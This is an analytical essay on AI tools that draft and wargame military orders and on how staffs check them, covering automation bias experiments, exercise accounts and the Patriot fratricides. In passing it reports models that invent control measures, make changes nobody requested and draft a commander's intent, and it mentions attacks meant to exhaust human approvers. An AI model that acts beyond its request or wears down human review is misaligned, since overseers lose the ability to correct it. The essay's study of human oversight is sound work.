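The brigade produced three complete operation orders, each in about 23 hours. When an order arrived from division, the staff gave it to an AI tool that picked out the tasks, limits and deadlines, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the warning order took under half an hour. Both times are short, but the twofold difference between accounts from the same headquarters suggests that nobody was timing it closely.

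The captains were most impressed by what they call voice-to-doctrine translation. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a complicated defence for 20 minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. One tool transcribed the discussion, and thirty minutes later another had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade order in the Army's format. Planners tend to think aloud, correcting themselves as they go. Someone normally has to turn that talk into the order's five paragraphs, which takes hours and can distort what the commander meant.

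The draft existed by about the thirteenth hour, so if this order took the usual 23 hours, the staff spent about ten more hours on it. An officer could describe FRAGORD 7 aloud in two minutes and get an AI draft almost at once, but people would still have to check it.

The brigade also used software for something closer to amending an order, which was keeping its planning documents consistent with one another. Each refinement of a plan changes the timeline, the task lists and the synchronisation matrix, a table of what every unit does in each period. Staffs spend a lot of effort making these match, and the brigade gave much of that work to software. The captains describe this as part of planning, though, and don't mention fragmentary orders.

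The time saved went to the battalions. Bell said they had finished their orders 72 hours ahead, so they could put in every planned obstacle, rehearse, and then add more. The defence held through three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots.

It is hard to know how much the software contributed to that. According to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026), the brigade also had 228 one-way attack drones, ground robots, and an intelligence bot that processed about 25,000 battlefield reports over ten days, or an average of one every 35 seconds. No other brigade fought the same battle without these tools. The captains write that most brigade staffs are much slower, but they give no times for other brigades or for their own before it adopted AI.

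### The errors the staff caught

The captains list four kinds of error in the software's output. Two involve control measures, the named lines, points and areas on a map that mark where units should move and fire. One example is a phase line, which units typically report crossing.

| Error | How it might look at the river | What could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit name | The order sends the 3rd Brigade to North | The list of units and their tasks |
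| Inverted phase lines | The 1st Brigade is to reach the far line before the near one | The map |
| Invented control measure | "Halt at Line AMBER", which does not exist | A search of the original order |
| Travel time wrong by 30 to 60 minutes | The 2nd Brigade leaves at 0415 and reaches North at 0530 or later, not 0500 | A route calculation |

If the 2nd Brigade arrived late, its boats would be on the water close to 0600, when the air cover may end. An early arrival would leave the brigade queuing on the bank within range of enemy artillery.

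An ordinary program could check for all four using the unit list, the map and the original order, which a staff already has. In the 3rd Brigade, section chiefs found them by reading. The captains credit training and discipline for this, and warn of "hidden confidence", their term for prose that was polished even where the facts were wrong.

People who took part in an exercise can reliably describe the kinds of mistakes the software made and how the staff worked around them. They can't supply an error rate, because the captains don't report how many errors the chiefs caught or in how many pages, and nobody can list the errors that everyone missed.

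A brigade could estimate the missed errors cheaply. Suppose two officers check the same draft separately. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The second officer found eight of the first officer's 12, or two-thirds. If that officer also finds two-thirds of all errors, the draft has

10 ÷ (2/3) = 15

errors. Between them the officers found 14, so about one remains. The true number is probably higher, because an error that is subtle enough to fool one officer is more likely to fool the other.

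### Version control and named validators

The captains advise other brigades to set up three things before they adopt AI. The first is a single source of truth, which is one agreed place to keep the current plan. The second is version control, which records each change to the plan so that everyone can tell which text is current. The third is named validators, who must each approve particular kinds of product. The captains think a brigade without these would be better off without AI.

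Version control matters more for fragmentary orders than for the operation orders the captains were writing. The division at the river is on its seventh amendment. If one planner's tool still has the plan from after FRAGORD 5, it can produce a well-written FRAGORD 7 that accidentally cancels FRAGORD 6. The validators might not notice, because every line would match some version of the plan they remember.

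Another weakness of dividing the checking by product is that every part can be right while nobody checks the whole, as Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of AI agents. In a division, checking the whole order would fall to the operations officer, who needs time to read it after the specialists have checked their parts.

### What the brigade kept from the software

The plans officer built courses of action by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer, without using the brigade's software. The software also did not decide the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. It did help to criticise existing plans, as when the brigade's executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions to put to the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

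Bell and the captains give different reasons for keeping courses of action away from AI. Bell says language models don't understand three-dimensional space well enough, which a better model could fix. The captains say this is the stage at which a headquarters decides what matters most and what to risk, and they consider those decisions the commander's job however good the model is.

The rotation also didn't test Bell's objection, because the plans officer never asked the software for a course of action. For the same reason, the rotation doesn't contradict the Air Force's DASH-3 result, in which the best program far outscored people at producing valid courses of action.

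### A wargame at Fort Leavenworth

Staffs need to test their courses of action but often skip that step when they are in a hurry. On 12 November 2025, the Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, tried to make the testing faster. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written for Small Wars Journal by the organisers and some of their students, describes the exercise, which was set in a fictional war in the Pacific. Two groups of 16 officers took part, having spent three days developing their plans.

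In each turn, the officers entered every unit's task, purpose and grid square in a spreadsheet. A language-model agent then returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions, fuel and intelligence. The officers conferred for 60 to 90 seconds, corrected what looked wrong and went on. A turn took 15 to 25 minutes. Groups using the agent finished nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand finished one or two.

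The organisers call this a fivefold gain. Their wording suggests that nine was the total for both groups. If so, each may have played only four or five turns, and the gain is between two- and fivefold. They also equate the nine turns with 900, because the agent used hundreds of random trials within each turn. But repeating the same move with different luck shows how risky that move is, not what would have happened if the officers had chosen another.

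The officers' corrections are the most useful part of the account. They had to make the enemy deadlier, because the model underestimated how many missiles a strong opponent would fire at once. They also corrected overly optimistic loss estimates and added a rule that supply bases stay where they are unless ordered to move, another case of a model making changes nobody requested. An optimistic model is particularly dangerous for testing a hurried amendment. If it underestimates the guns covering North, sending both brigades there will look safer than it is.

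In the sixth turn, the agent noticed before the supply planners did that a forward base was about to run short of fuel. The organisers also report that the AI-assisted officers identified 40% more risks and alternatives than the others, but they don't explain how they counted them. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, the college's official account, reports that students and instructors built the game in a little over a week. The account also credits the agent with "128,000 different data points", apparently a misreading of the agent's context window, the 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in at once.

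A 20-minute turn would just fit into the 40 minutes the division has at the river. The staff could test FRAGORD 7 once before issuing it, provided the plan was already in the spreadsheet and somebody had prepared the agent. The organisers estimate that a new staff would need three to five days to prepare.

### Software as the corps headquarters

*AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Thad Weist, an instructor at the college, describes an earlier exercise there in which AI helped play a headquarters that issues guidance during a fight. For two weeks, 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division in a simulated river crossing. A division needs a corps above it to send reports, answer questions and change priorities, but the only officer available to play the corps was a medical specialist with little experience of targeting. A language model did much of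 the corps's work, using doctrine, the corps order and the students' briefing slides.

When the controllers put a neighbouring division 12 hours behind, the model generated two new intelligence questions about a gap that might open between the divisions. Its output also included reports of damage to enemy units and a warning about new rocket launchers near the crossing sites. Its summaries averaged 20 pages, whereas summaries in earlier years had rarely exceeded three. They included an updated commander's intent, which the 3rd Brigade would not have let software decide, and guidance on moving air support between units. In a real operation, a corps might well send this material as a fragmentary order.

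Invented details do less harm in an exercise than in war. If the model invents a rocket battery during an exercise, the battery becomes part of the scenario, and the division's intelligence staff can usefully search for it. In war, the same error would send drones to look for a battery that does not exist. Weist also reports that the model began to forecast the enemy's moves five days ahead after the staff had fed its earlier summaries back into it. In a real headquarters, reusing summaries this way could turn an early guess into an accepted fact.

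Weist did not measure errors or what the students learned, and warns that officers under time pressure may accept such products uncritically. The medical officer probably could not have corrected a mistake about targeting. The Army's Special Warfare Center and School has a rule for AI in exercise control that would also suit this case. It treats AI outputs as drafts, and humans "remain the release authority".

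### Who uses the tool, and when

Unlike the students at Fort Leavenworth, whose exercise depended on the software, students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College could choose whether to use a language model. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports on the 2024–25 academic year, when a small number of students had a model available in four of the college's five planning exercises. The college surveyed these students, and the vendor tracked how often they used the model.

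Students used the AI most during mission analysis, early in the process, and much less afterwards. Those who kept using it after that said they got better answers, though they may just have been the students who were good at using it. Many of the others were keen at first but became frustrated when they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and often found it easier to ask the person at the next desk.

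Officers also turned to the model more readily outside their own field. An artillery officer was much keener to use it when assigned to plan supplies or information operations than when planning artillery. This is a sensible way to learn the basics, but it means people rely on the software most where they are least able to spot its mistakes. The 3rd Brigade had section chiefs to catch the software's errors, but a division that loses its electronic warfare officer might ask a model about jamming and have nobody who can judge the answer.

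The trial didn't compare the quality of plans made with and without the model, and today's models are considerably better than the one it used. The habits may persist, however. To address them, Chapa and Cantu propose changing how the team works, with prepared prompts and fixed points at which planners must compare their work with the model's. For a fragmentary order, one such point could come just before the commander decides, with a standard question about which tasks in the old order no longer serve their purpose.

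### A coherent plan with a missing decision

Checks for wrong names and times would miss some failures. Denzel (2026) describes one from U.S. Forces Japan in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*. Planners there used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting platform, and also tried other models through a service called Ask Sage.

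The headquarters was planning its own transformation. It has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time. The planners asked the models for a single framework to cover all of this. Each framework was orderly and defensible, but each failed in a different place, usually because it ranked one role below another when nobody had decided on that ranking. The planners eventually advised the commander to accept three separate roles.

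Denzel, a Marine Corps planner, concludes that AI makes complete, balanced plans so easy to produce that a staff can brief one before anybody has chosen what matters most. In the river crossing, a model might write "Division protects both brigades throughout the crossing". The division can't do this, because the jamming ends before the 2nd Brigade gets its boats. Someone has to decide whether to accept that risk, which is easier to overlook when the order reads as if the decision has already been made.

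This is one planner's experience of work that is much slower than amending an order. The planners had the model produce several competing versions and looked for where each failed, and that method could still work at 0205. A division staff could ask for three versions of FRAGORD 7 and spend ten minutes comparing what each gives up. The commander would learn more from that comparison than from a single version with better prose.

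### The exercises of 2026

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's project to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and other functions with shared data and applications. The 4th Infantry Division tried it in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting, then across the division in Ivy Mass in May 2026. In July, about 10,000 of its soldiers took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6 in the California desert. If software were drafting fragmentary orders during a simulated battle, these exercises would be a likely place to find it.

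None of the public accounts of the Army's Ivy Mass and Capstone 6 exercises describes AI writing a fragmentary order. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) lists "real-time mission planning" among the uses of AI, but its worked example is a fire mission. In Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026), Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, said after Capstone 6 that what really worked was seeing where friendly and enemy forces were. The Army also brought COA-GPT to Capstone 6, but has published no results from it.

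Accounts of exercises with allies also do not mention AI writing orders. In Arrcade Strike, a British-led corps ran its headquarters beneath London with a system called Asgard, which the British Army's *Deep Underground* describes as bringing together data from sensors, satellites and intelligence. The US Army's V Corps and its allies used Maven in Warfighter Exercise 26-03, where DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* mentions AI-enabled targeting. NATO Allied Command Transformation planned to test AI for designing and running its October exercise, Steadfast Duel. In April, according to Lacdan, the US Army's I Corps tried AI-enhanced command tools with units as far apart as Alaska and Australia.

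Some staff officer has probably used a chatbot to draft a fragmentary order in an exercise by now, because US forces have had a general-purpose AI website, GenAI.mil, since late 2025. But no results from such use appear in the public accounts.

The published time savings come from companies. Onebrief's *Compressing Army Planning Timelines from Hours to Minutes* (2026) quotes an unnamed user in the Ivy Sting exercises whose work took 30 or 40 minutes instead of three hours. Onebrief, which supplies NGC2's planning software, attributes the gain to planners using a shared live map instead of briefing from slides, so AI may have contributed little to it.

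Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page offering an e-book, claims a 36% saving in strategic and operational planning time. It cites results from Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit project that brings AI agents to planners at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. The figure is the vendor's own, and the page doesn't explain what Scale AI timed or what it compared the result with. Even if a division at the river saved 36% of its 40 minutes, a company would gain only about six minutes under the one-third rule.

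The Army is expanding NGC2 anyway. In October it awarded a contract to Anduril, which leads the work on the shared data layer. The contract will take the system to I Corps first, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026). The Army is also paying nine companies, including Onebrief, $93.6 million over a year to build applications, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026).

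### When the connection fails

The 3rd Brigade's tools ran on unclassified networks with a reliable connection. The captains doubt that all of the tools would work in a war, where the enemy would try to cut the connection and the orders would be classified. They write that a headquarters that needs a commercial cloud service to produce orders depends on that service as it does on water or fuel.

Exercises on a friendly training network don't show how much less reliable the connection would be in war, or when it would fail. An enemy is most likely to jam a division while attacking it, which is also when the plan is most likely to need changing. A cloud service that is available 95% of the time over a month may well be unavailable in the hour after shells land on South.

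In Ivy Sting 4, a 4th Infantry Division exercise that finished in February 2026, a simulated jammer cut a cavalry squadron off from the division's cloud. The squadron kept track of its own units and carried on with its tasks, then found the jammer and destroyed it with mortars. Its commander said data flowed "seamlessly" in both directions once the link came back, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026). In Ivy Mass, a team playing the enemy attacked the division's network with cyber and electronic means. Capstone 6 also involved desert heat. Soldiers described overheating equipment and semi-frequent connection problems, and some kept antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026).

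Restoring a unit's data link doesn't undo what the unit did while it was cut off. Suppose jamming isolates the 2nd Brigade from 0205 to 0430. It receives neither the warning order nor FRAGORD 7, so at 0315 it sets off for South as the original order requires. When the link returns at 0430, the new plan appears on the brigade's screens within seconds, but several hundred vehicles are already on the wrong road. Faster drafting would not have helped, but a brigade commander who knew the purpose of the crossing and sent scouts ahead might have stopped in time.

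Running the software locally would reduce the dependence on distant servers. In Ivy Mass, the computers in Ellis's armoured command vehicle could run applications without the cloud. But there is far less computing power near the front. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) quotes Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI for the Army's command systems, describing computing down at the foxhole as "an entirely different story". A staff may therefore have to switch from a large model in the cloud to a smaller one in a vehicle partway through a battle. The smaller model may make different mistakes from those the section chiefs have learned to look for in the larger one.

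The captains advise brigades to find out which tools work on a poor connection and to rehearse planning without any of them. Bell also wants soldiers who can still fight without the technology. A staff that dictates its orders to software would therefore need to write a few by hand regularly.

A short order, once written, takes very little bandwidth to send. An officer could read FRAGORD 7 over a voice radio in about a minute and a half, while one of the 20-page summaries from the simulated corps at Fort Leavenworth would take around an hour.

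## Whether people can check a machine-written order in seconds

At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading, an officer needs two and a half minutes to read a 600-word order and a little over 40 seconds to read FRAGORD 7, which has about 170 words. An officer who approved FRAGORD 7 after ten seconds would have read only about 40 words, reaching partway through the concept of the operation but not any unit's task.

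Reading alone does not verify the order's facts. Suppose the 600-word order contains 30 times, places, unit names and quantities, and that comparing each with the map or the old order takes 20 seconds. That adds ten minutes to the reading time, for a total of twelve and a half. Three named validators, of the kind the 3rd Brigade's captains recommend, could split the 30 facts and check them in a little over three minutes, though someone would still have to read the whole order afterwards. The 30 facts and 20 seconds are guesses, but any staff could replace them by timing itself on an old order.

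The delay harms subordinate units less than one might expect. The table applies the one-third rule to the 120 minutes remaining at the river.

| What the division does | Time the company gets |
|---|---|
| Software drafts the order in a minute, nobody reads it | 53 minutes |
| Software drafts it, one officer reads it once | 52 minutes |
| Software drafts it, one officer reads it and checks 30 facts | 47 minutes |
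| The staff plans by hand for 40 minutes | 36 minutes |

A full check by one person takes about six minutes of the company's time and still leaves it much better off than a slow staff would, so a division seldom has to approve an order in seconds. The exceptions come late, such as when a report arrives at 0355 that the enemy has mined the bank at North. More often, people hurry because the software has already put a finished order on the screen, which makes every further minute look like delay.

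### Why people accept what a machine gives them

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An officer who approves a draft that moves the jamming to 0450, when corps will stop it at 0420, commits an error of commission. If the draft leaves the jamming unchanged and the officer therefore never asks whether it still covers the 2nd Brigade, the error is one of omission.

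Anchoring is a bias toward the first number or idea a person sees. It can distort a person's judgment even when they do not accept the machine's answer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a review of research on human oversight, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

Automation bias gets worse when a program has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is partly reasonable, since checking a reliable program usually turns up nothing. If 97% of a program's orders are sound, an officer who reviews eight a day will see a bad one about every four days. A person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake,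 Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when software works faster than people can review, and warns that it can set in long before any failure gets through. A staff could therefore stop checking orders properly and not find out for months.

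Researchers disagree more about time pressure. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that hurry makes people rely on tools. The experiment with pathologists described below supports this, but the paper reporting it also cites work in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. Someone in a hurry may accept the machine's answer to save effort, or may ignore it because reading it also takes time.

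### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Each looked at 20 tissue images and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real program that did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

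The AI helped overall. The table shows how far the average estimate was from the true figure, in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI also introduced new errors. A laboratory test of tumour DNA needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted how often someone followed the AI from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong one. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, with 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without it. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. The average miss was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though with only 19 cases in each group, chance could explain some of that difference.

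To measure anchoring, they treated each final answer as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

The weight w runs from 0, when a person ignores the AI, to 1, when they adopt its answer completely. It was about 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Suppose an officer believes the 2nd Brigade needs 75 minutes to reach North, and the draft order allows 45. With a weight of 0.41 the officer settles on about 63 minutes, and with 0.48 on about 61. If the officer's first judgment was right, the brigade arrives at 0530, about a quarter of an hour later than the officer now expects. The countdown accounts for only about two minutes of that error. Most of the error comes from having seen the AI's estimate, so giving the officer more time would not remove it.

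Experience reduced reliance on the AI. Participants who had been confident working alone relied on it less, while those who felt confident working with it relied on it more. Participants were also more confident when they had the AI, so an officer's confidence in a machine-written order is weak evidence that the order is right.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

The best experiment with military participants builds on *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. The survey found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it. Those with almost no knowledge were slightly averse to it, and those with the most were better calibrated.

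In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. Each cadet had ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. The cadet then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

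In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could have made this error. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The 8.3% is more useful to a commander because it estimates how often cadets switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, which was about one time in twelve.

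They also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These rates would make distrust a much bigger problem than blind trust, but they probably overstate it. The calculation uses 516 cadet trials, which is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions ≈ 524). The 44.4% therefore seems to include cadets who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

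Cadets paid little attention to whether the advice came from a person or a machine, but they switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The description carried no information, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct. The cadets could not have known that, and giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. A program's excellent test score will influence staff at a headquarters in the same way, including on problems unlike those in the test.

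The cadets had volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit and had studied AI as part of their education. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become much more familiar. The design could not detect errors of omission, because every trial that allowed a change of mind began with a recommendation. Judging an aircraft by three features is also much simpler than judging an order. A cadet could see everything needed for the answer, but nothing in FRAGORD 7's paragraph for the 2nd Brigade shows that the brigade has lost its jamming.

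### When nothing looks wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues came closer to that problem by asking 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks detected, and sometimes had a defect that they missed. The researchers recorded where people looked, what they clicked and how sure they felt.

People readily caught defects that made a check fail, but they often missed those that didn't, while feeling highly confident. Many of those who missed a defect had reviewed the work. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others produced evidence of it but misread it.

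A staff officer can fail in the same way by spending five careful minutes confirming every grid reference in an order that is missing a task. Time spent on review is therefore a poor measure of its quality. A better measure is whether the officer did anything that would have revealed the error if it had been there. For the 2nd Brigade, that means comparing its crossing time with the times of everything that is supposed to protect it.

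### Two exercises at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf report two incidents from July 2025 that resemble these findings. On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a wargame about the Pacific. The instructors at first discouraged them from using AI because of earlier experience. As soon as they had permission, one team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network, for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team changed course so late that it nearly lost the game.

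The incident is more worrying than a failure to notice the flaw, because the team had found it and one member still treated the machine's approval as a reason not to act on it. At the river, that half hour would be a quarter of the time before the crossing.

In an exercise on 1 July, students in the Army strategists' basic course had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither their papers nor the software's output mentioned Taiwan. The scenario did not mention it either, the students apparently did not ask what they had left out, and the software, GPT-4o, is far behind current models. These facts offer a simpler explanation than Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that language models cannot reason about the unprecedented. The exercise's lead facilitator also remarked that student proposals had tended to omit Taiwan since it dropped out of the news, so people were already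 overlooking it, and the software did not correct them. A staff that relies on a draft to remind it of the jamming risks the same kind of omission.

The evidence is anecdotal, as Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge. It also includes no comparison team without the software, which matters because teams of officers defended bad plans long before computers. The incidents do show that the effects found in controlled experiments can appear among serving officers when they are planning.

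### One minute to overrule a Patriot

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings.

The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight towards it. The crew sent an electronic query asking whether the object was friendly but received no reply, because the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, in line with their rules of engagement.

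The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted it. The programmers had based the definition on missiles from all over the world and had not narrowed it to the threat from Iraq. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

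The crew also had little to check the display against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. A human check adds little if the person has only the machine's output to go on, as when an officer judges a draft order by the explanation that came with it.

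Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how a human check on the Patriot system failed. Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had warned the Army about over-reliance on Patriot's automatic mode in 1992. After the Tornado shootdown, units kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a "second look" before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. The officer did not realise that this order gave up the chance to veto the launch. Staffs that connect drafting software to units or drones could repeat the mistake if an officer presses "approve" only to confirm having read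 an order, and the program then sends it.

Hawley traces the crews' trust to the 1991 Gulf War, after which success led to complacency and the Army cut training and crew experience. A general told Hawley's laboratory that the problem of alertness was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Even an accurate system was likely to raise false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft in 30 days. If the computer had misclassified only one flight in a thousand as a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms against nine real ones, so fewer than one alarm in five would have been genuine. Software that checks thousands of reports for departures from a plan can also raise mostly false alarms if real departures are rare.

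The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with at least eight of the nine enemy missiles destroyed. It recommended giving operators more control. A division at the river has advantages the crew lacked, including more than a minute to decide, specialists in the room and a telephone to corps. These advantages help only if the staff uses them before approving the order.

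### Which remedies work

Showing an officer only what has changed shortens the reading but cannot reveal a needed change that is missing. Drawing attention to text also doesn't necessarily make people more critical of it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutoring sessions, some participants saw highlighted passages along with the AI's verdict, and the highlighting had no notable effect on over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, experienced tutors who saw only its verdict were wrong 66% of the time, and lay people 75.5%. The comparison is loose because those highlights explained the AI's reasoning and did not mark changes. A more useful display for the river crossing would put each changed task next to every unchanged task it depends on, such as "2nd Brigade crosses from 0500" beside "jamming ends at 0420".

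Automatic constraint checks can find that conflict without relying on anyone's attention, provided somebody has written the constraint down. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people missed the defects that the checks had passed, which suggests that the checks may make reviewers less careful. They are still worth having. Suppose 100 drafts contain ten serious errors. An officer who catches half of them leaves five. If a program first removes eight, only two remain, even if the officer catches neither. The remaining errors will be ones the program cannot detect, so the officer should look for those instead of rechecking details the program can check, such as grid references.

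Another proposal is to make approval stricter as the change gets larger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that companies are already struggling to have people approve every action. Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue, in which people click through so many requests that they stop reading them, and Microsoft argues for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Armies make a similar distinction between execution and adjustment decisions. But the size of a change is hard to measure, since a tiny edit, such as postponing the crossing by an hour, can do the most harm. A better trigger would be whether the change breaks a commitment to another headquarters, exposes a unit or cannot be undone. The Singapore document also mentions work at Google DeepMind on attacks designed to tire out human approvers. An enemy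 who learned the threshold for stricter approval might create many small disruptions, each just below it.

Approving branches in advance lets people check them when they are alert. The day before the crossing, the staff could have spent an hour on "if we lose South", found the gap in the jamming and asked corps for more. At 0200 an officer would then have needed only a minute to confirm that South was closed, North was open and corps had agreed. Software makes this more practical because it can draft branches that a staff would not have time to write.

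No experiment described here tests that idea with staffs, and the Patriot case shows how it can fail. The crew applied a decision others had made in advance, which was to fire in self-defence if a track met certain criteria. Those criteria were too broad for the place and the day. An approved branch therefore needs narrow conditions, an expiry time and someone able to say that the situation does not match those conditions.

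Wilcox and Metcalf want people to think about a problem before putting it to the machine, and the research on anchoring gives a good reason to. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which may be one reason so few switched to wrong answers, but no group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered. The pathologists had also made their own estimates, two weeks earlier, and the AI still influenced them. The War College players began without AI and still anchored on its plan. Forming a view first probably helps most when the view is specific and written down. Before opening the draft, the commander could take 30 seconds to write down what to do with the 2nd Brigade and what would worry them most about it.

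Making reviewers reason about a plan helps less than one would hope. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for office writing tasks, some containing deliberate errors. One group examined the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Those who examined assumptions accepted bad work less often than those who asked "what if", but not significantly less often than those given no exercise. After adjustment for individual and task differences, examining assumptions was associated with lower accuracy than no exercise. Participants rated the combination of both exercises the most helpful, though it did not significantly improve accuracy. A headquarters should therefore be wary of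 adopting a checklist just because officers like it.

A second model can check every line without fatigue. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, together they miss 4% when their misses are independent, but still 20% when they miss the same ones. Models that learned from similar text, or that read the same faulty report, will miss some of the same errors. Srinivasan and colleagues found that most forms of added review failed to close the safety gap in teams of AI agents. The undergraduate thesis summarised in *AI-nuclear integration* reports automation bias in language models as well as in people, so one model may defer to another's advice.

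Agreement between models can also make the human checker less careful. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures the pressure to conform that a majority of AIs creates across 50 prediction tasks. An officer who sees that three models have approved an order will need unusual confidence to object. The second model will probably be more useful if it never sees the first one's explanation. It could receive the old order and the latest reports, and answer a question such as "what protects the 2nd Brigade while it crosses?" The staff can then compare that answer with the draft.

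Some of the best remedies involve the reviewers rather than the screen. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise their own fatigue, and preserving the skills they need to judge the work. An officer who has not written an order by hand for a year will find it harder to see what an order is missing.

### Tired officers also make mistakes

Defenders of the software can fairly argue that the alternative to an imperfectly checked machine order is one written by an exhausted human staff. In DASH-3, only 48% of people's own courses of action were valid. Working alone, the pathologists did worse when they had only ten seconds, but with the AI they were on average closer to the truth in ten seconds than they had been alone with no time limit. People also wrongly overrule machines. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone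 aboard. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

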